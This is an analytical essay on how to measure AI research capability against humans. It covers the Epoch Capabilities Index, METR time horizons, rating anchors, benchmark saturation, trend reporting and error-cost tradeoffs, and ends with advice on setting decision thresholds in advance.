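People and AI agents can be placed on one scale only if they find the same tasks hard. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models, but calls using a single axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Research tasks have the same problem. Agents are much better at rerunning code than at choosing research questions, so a research benchmark needs a separate scale for each type of task.

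### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same idea to link whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links between them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer.

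The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. A model at 170, for example, is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

New data and changes in method can move the score of a model that hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166, and Epoch AI later listed it at 169. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the Bayesian model that the index now uses gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) points out that the result depends on how analysts handle perfect scores. The logistic curve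 never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and analysts have to replace it with something slightly lower. With α = 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1 on software. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Researchers can use the same method for a social science benchmark, but the index itself is a poor guide to how well a model does social science.

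### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, on this measure, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon isn't the time the AI takes, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

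METR has people attempt each task, averages the times of the successful attempts, and runs each agent on the task several times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles.

Suppose an agent completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. The logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), is 1.21 for the first group and −0.62 for the second. It falls by 1.83 over three doublings of task length, or 0.61 per doubling, so β = 0.61. It reaches zero, where the chance of success is 50%, about two doublings above one hour, so the time horizon is about four hours. The same line gives an 80% chance at about 49 minutes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon is fairly reliable only on much shorter tasks. This slope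 is typical. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks.

The January 2026 revision changed the results for models that had not themselves changed.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version), horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
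| Claude Opus 4.5, horizon (95% interval) | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Without the reruns, the increase from GPT-4's old figure to GPT-5's new one would have reflected both AI progress and the change in tasks.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but those tasks were soon too short to measure the next model well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would fall.

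The curve also gives odd results near that limit. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this overstated its real performance, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

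In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results that include new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours aren't directly comparable to Opus 4.6's 12 hours because the tasks are different.

The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

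Before they use time horizons, designers of a research benchmark should check that the time a task takes humans predicts whether agents succeed at it. METR leaves out benchmarks on which β is below 0.25 for most models. Research tasks could easily fail that test. An agent may have little trouble rebuilding a dataset that would take a person two days, yet miss a miscoded variable that an economist who knows the data might notice in five minutes.

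### Ratings from pairwise contests

Pairwise ratings, such as the TrueSkill scores in Project APE's tournament, have no fixed zero either. Suppose a human paper has an Elo rating of 1600, an AI paper has 1400, and the system keeps the average at 1500. A new AI paper then joins and is exactly as good as the human one. To keep the average at 1500, those two papers must both be rated 1567, and the old AI paper falls 33 points to 1367, even though its text hasn't changed.

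The remedy is to hold the human papers' ratings fixed. The old AI paper then stays at 1400 and the new one enters at 1600. Published papers make good anchors because their text doesn't change, but the judge must also stay the same, or a new judge must rejudge a sample of the old pairs. If AI papers win every contest against human papers, those contests can't show how far ahead the AI papers are. Organisers should therefore keep older AI papers in the pool, so that new papers have opponents they sometimes lose to.

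### Why steady progress can look like a slowdown

Suppose the best agent's ability rises by one unit a year. The table shows its scores on two benchmarks, with difficulties of 0 and 4.

| Year | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who saw only the hard one would conclude that it was accelerating. The easy benchmark is close to saturation, the point where scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate systems. In this model, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so an attempt at a task with a 98% success rate provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% rate.

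Converting scores to abilities corrects for this if the logistic curve is right, but nobody can check the curve well near the ceiling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units known to be equal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example in METR's data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required much less improvement than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

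The practical solution is to add harder tasks while the best agents still fail many of the old ones, so that evaluators can score the same agents on both sets for a round or two. This gets expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

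Real changes of pace are also hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, progress was about 1.95 times as fast after spring 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. A yearly research benchmark would have only five data points after five years, too few to establish a change of pace unless it was very large.

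### How to report a trend

Organisers should plot each result at the model's release date rather than the test date. They may test a model months after its release, and plotting a weak old model at the test date could make progress appear to have stalled. They should also state which period the trend covers, because the doubling time depends on it. In METR's data up to January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

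Every point, and every change between points, needs an uncertainty interval. Intervals that allow for a new set of tasks are too wide for comparing two models on the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. For that comparison, the organisers should calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each task and give an interval based on those differences.

The best system and the typical one need separate lines. Like the best of several human attempts, the highest AI score tends to rise with the number of systems tested, even if the added systems are no better. With a standard error of 4 points, the highest score among ten equally good systems will average about 6 points above their true level. A median avoids most of this bias, provided the organisers choose systems by a rule set beforehand. METR says its published results aren't a complete record of the most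 capable models.

Cost affects the trend too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. An agent with a budget of $50 per paper can therefore do more work each year even if the best models don't improve. A chart could include one line for scores at a fixed $50, which would be more useful to a journal, and another for the best scores at any cost, which would be more useful to someone watching for the automation of research.

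For example, a yearly report might state that the best agent released in 2027 reproduced 82% of papers (interval 74% to 88%) at up to $50 per paper, that the median agent reproduced 68%, and that the best agent scored 6 points higher on the anchor items than the previous year's best agent (interval 1 to 11).

If scores of 60%, 70% and 80% in three successive years were extended in a straight line, they would reach an impossible 110% three years later. Time horizons have no upper limit, but extending them is still risky. In a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if it doubled every 3.6 months, but to about 89 hours if it doubled every seven months. Both figures assume that longer tasks get harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to take that for granted.

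Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is even to check such a prediction. In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, that seemed much too low, and Cotra guessed more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR was using. We can't tell which forecast was closer, because the 27 hours METR reported in November comes from harder tasks, and the old set can't measure horizons that long.

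## What does it show when an AI score passes the human score?

When agents outscore researchers on a benchmark, it shows that they did better on those tasks under those conditions. It takes evidence from outside the benchmark to show that they are better at that kind of work in general, that they could replace a researcher, or that they will speed up a field. Whether to use AI also depends on its price and on how much harm its mistakes do.

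### Four claims that a higher score might support

Suppose an agent reproduces 85% of a benchmark's papers and people reproduce 75%, with an interval for the gap that lies entirely above zero.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| AI is better on these tasks | None, if the test was fair |
| AI is better at reproducing social science results | Similar scores on new papers from other journals and fields, including papers with messy files |
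| AI can replace a researcher | Whole projects in which nobody picks the task, prepares the files or catches the mistakes for it |
| AI speeds up the field | More sound findings per year, since more analyses or papers could simply mean more to check |

A high AI score in biology may not carry over to practical work. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether beginners could use such knowledge in a laboratory. They randomly gave 153 novices either AI models or only the internet for eight weeks, and found that AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The models are old now, and a trained virologist might have got more out of them.

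A test can also be easier than the real setting. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An agent that has only worked with tidy replication packages could do as badly with a ministry's raw files.

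There is more opinion than measurement on whether AI can replace researchers. Furman, who led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, told Irwin that in the same job now he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI over 20 staff who had PhDs or were working towards them. The council would still need people for meetings, the press and Congress, but he called that a fraction of its work. Few people are better placed to judge, though Furman would still decide what the AI should work on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among the most optimistic about AI research, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he accepts that models are less productive in ordinary jobs because they are weak at learning.

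### A higher average with more severe errors

Suppose a policy institute commissions reports from people or from AI. The AI reports average 88 out of 100 on a benchmark and the human ones 80, and each missing point costs the institute $100 in editing. The benchmark separately counts severe errors, which reverse a report's main conclusion. They occur in 8% of the AI reports and 2% of the human ones.

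The institute can also pay $300 to have a report checked. The check catches three quarters of the severe errors, and we assume for simplicity that correcting them costs nothing. The table shows the average cost per report, including editing, checking and uncaught errors.

| Cost of one severe error | AI | AI, checked | People | People, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | **$1,360** | $1,540 | $2,040 | $2,310 |
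| $30,000 | $3,600 | **$2,100** | $2,600 | $2,450 |
| $200,000 | $17,200 | $5,500 | $6,000 | **$3,300** |

The scores are the same in every row, but the best choice differs. If a severe error costs little, as in an internal briefing that others will review, the institute's best choice is unchecked AI. If a severe error costs $30,000, checked AI is best. Above about $53,000, checked human work is cheaper than checked AI work. If an AI report also costs $1,000 less to produce, that threshold rises to $120,000.

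The quality of the check matters as much as the scores. If the checker is another language model that misses some of the same problems, it might catch only 40% of the AI's severe errors. Checked AI work would then cost $2,940 in the middle row, more than human work costs with or without a check. An institute therefore needs to know how many AI errors its check catches, and most benchmarks don't measure that.

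### When a lower score is good enough

Price can matter more than accuracy when there are thousands of papers to screen. Gao and Xiao spent $553 on AI robustness assessments of ten papers, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. Brodeur and colleagues give an average cost of $365 for people to reproduce a study, more than six times the AI median, although the two jobs aren't identical.

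Suppose a funder has $600,000 to look for grave errors in 5,000 papers, 500 of which have one. People find 80% of the errors in the papers they check, at $365 per paper, so the money covers about 1,640 papers and they find about 130 errors. AI finds only 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, but at $55 per paper it can screen all 5,000 for $275,000. It flags 750 papers, 300 of them correctly. People then check those 750 for $274,000 and confirm about 240 errors. Screening with AI first therefore yields nearly twice as many confirmed errors for about $50,000 less, even though AI is less accurate than people.

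That advantage depends on the false alarm rate. If AI wrongly flagged 40% of the sound papers, people would have 2,100 flagged papers to check but enough money for only 890. They would confirm about 100 errors, fewer than if the funder had not used AI. A benchmark for screening tools should therefore report the false alarm rate as well as the share of errors found.

### From faster tasks to finished work

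Software developers started using agents earlier than most researchers did, so we have better evidence on what happens to their finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

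Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code, H is the human work that follows, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

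People can move some of the time they save to the later stages. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, covers the case where every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double output.

The extra software hasn't led to more use either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study wasn't a randomized experiment and didn't directly measure software quality. Research could differ from software, but it has similar later stages, including peer review and getting other researchers to read the paper.

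Researchers' own accounts describe much larger time savings on single studies. In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI*, Wallsten (2026) estimates that an evaluation of six broadband subsidy programmes, which took about two weeks, would once have taken a year with a research assistant. Claude assembled the data, ran the regressions and drafted text. OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate the regressions, and its results matched 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables, with rounding errors accounting for the other two.

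The match is good evidence that the code did what the report describes, but it is no evidence that the comparison groups were fair, because Codex repeated the same design. Wallsten chose the questions, designs and comparison groups, and describes AI as replacing the research assistant. So the account supports the claim that AI can speed up an expert's work, but not that it can replace the expert.

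The best evidence that AI is speeding up a whole research effort comes from AI development itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

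That estimate could be far off. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it doesn't show that open-ended research has sped up as much.

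### What Kapoor and Patel disagree about

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to test drugs. They want researchers to look for one.

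Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but argues that this is enough for AI research because AI companies want training methods that work better, which they can measure, whereas mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject. AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without being good at asking questions.

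Patel's comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out is slow and expensive. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned promising ideas after tests that were too small. An agent that did the same with training methods could discard good ones.

Kapoor and colleagues claim that the gap between the two kinds of task is growing. The shadow evaluations are good evidence that the gap exists, but a single round can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat these tests regularly with better models, which would show whether it is. The table gives some results that would help settle the disagreement.

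| Future result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Scores on checkable tasks keep rising, but experts keep rejecting agents' open-ended papers | Kapoor and colleagues on the growing distance |
| Experts start accepting most of those papers | Patel on the timing, and it would count against a growing distance |
| Experts still reject the papers, but agents find training methods that beat the best researchers' methods in full-size models | Patel's argument that checkable tasks are enough for AI research |
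| Agents match researchers on both kinds of task, but the number of sound published findings hardly rises | Kapoor and colleagues on institutions setting the pace |

The first and third results could both happen, and so could the second and fourth, because the two sides' claims are partly about different things. AI could transform AI research within two years while economics journals still take two years to publish a paper.

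A single benchmark result is unlikely to bring forecasters much closer to agreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Suppose AI passes people on a research benchmark, and both agree that this was twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A forecaster who started at 20% should then move to 33%, and one who started at 50% should move to 67%, which leaves them about as far apart as before.

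### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

Journals, funders and AI developers can decide in advance what they will do at a given score, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or lower the bar for a convenient one. The threshold should depend on the cost of errors, so it can differ from the human score. For example, if a severe error costs the policy institute $100,000, checked AI work becomes cheaper than checked human work once the AI's rate of severe errors falls from 8% to about 5%, even though the human rate is 2%.

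A journal might be deciding whether agents should take over routine reproduction. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) proposes building AI checks into editorial work and eventually running them continuously on published papers. It treats a failed reproduction as a sign of incomplete documentation, so it would be sensible to ask the authors for more detail first. The journal also has to decide beforehand how large a mismatch counts as a failure. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) recommends simple threshold rules for studies that use language models to process data, because those studies rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice.

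A funder that uses human forecasts of which findings will replicate could commit to switching to AI forecasts if they are more accurate on two successive sets of new replications. Requiring two sets makes the funder less likely to switch because of a lucky result. The funder should also state when it would switch back.

AI developers already use thresholds, but Anthropic's experience shows that they are hard to word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.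 A threshold is more useful if it names the test, the score and the people who will judge the result, so that everyone who sees the same evidence reaches the same verdict.

A precise threshold is also easier to aim at. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, submitted three papers for review to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can interpret that result because they know about all three papers. If a developer submitted 60 papers that each had a 5% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about 95% of the time, and the result would look just as impressive if the developer announced only that paper. A threshold rule should therefore require developers to register every attempt, or allow only one entry per round.

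Authors can aim at a score too. If a journal uses a known AI checker, authors will run it themselves before submitting. Many will fix real mistakes, which is good. But Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that agents can search through specifications with little time or effort, which leaves more room for choices readers never see. An author could have an agent try hundreds of specifications and submit one that gives a striking result and passes the checker. The share of papers the checker flags would fall, whether or not the papers had improved. To find out if they had, the journal would need economists to examine a random sample of the papers that passed, using checks that authors can't run in advance.
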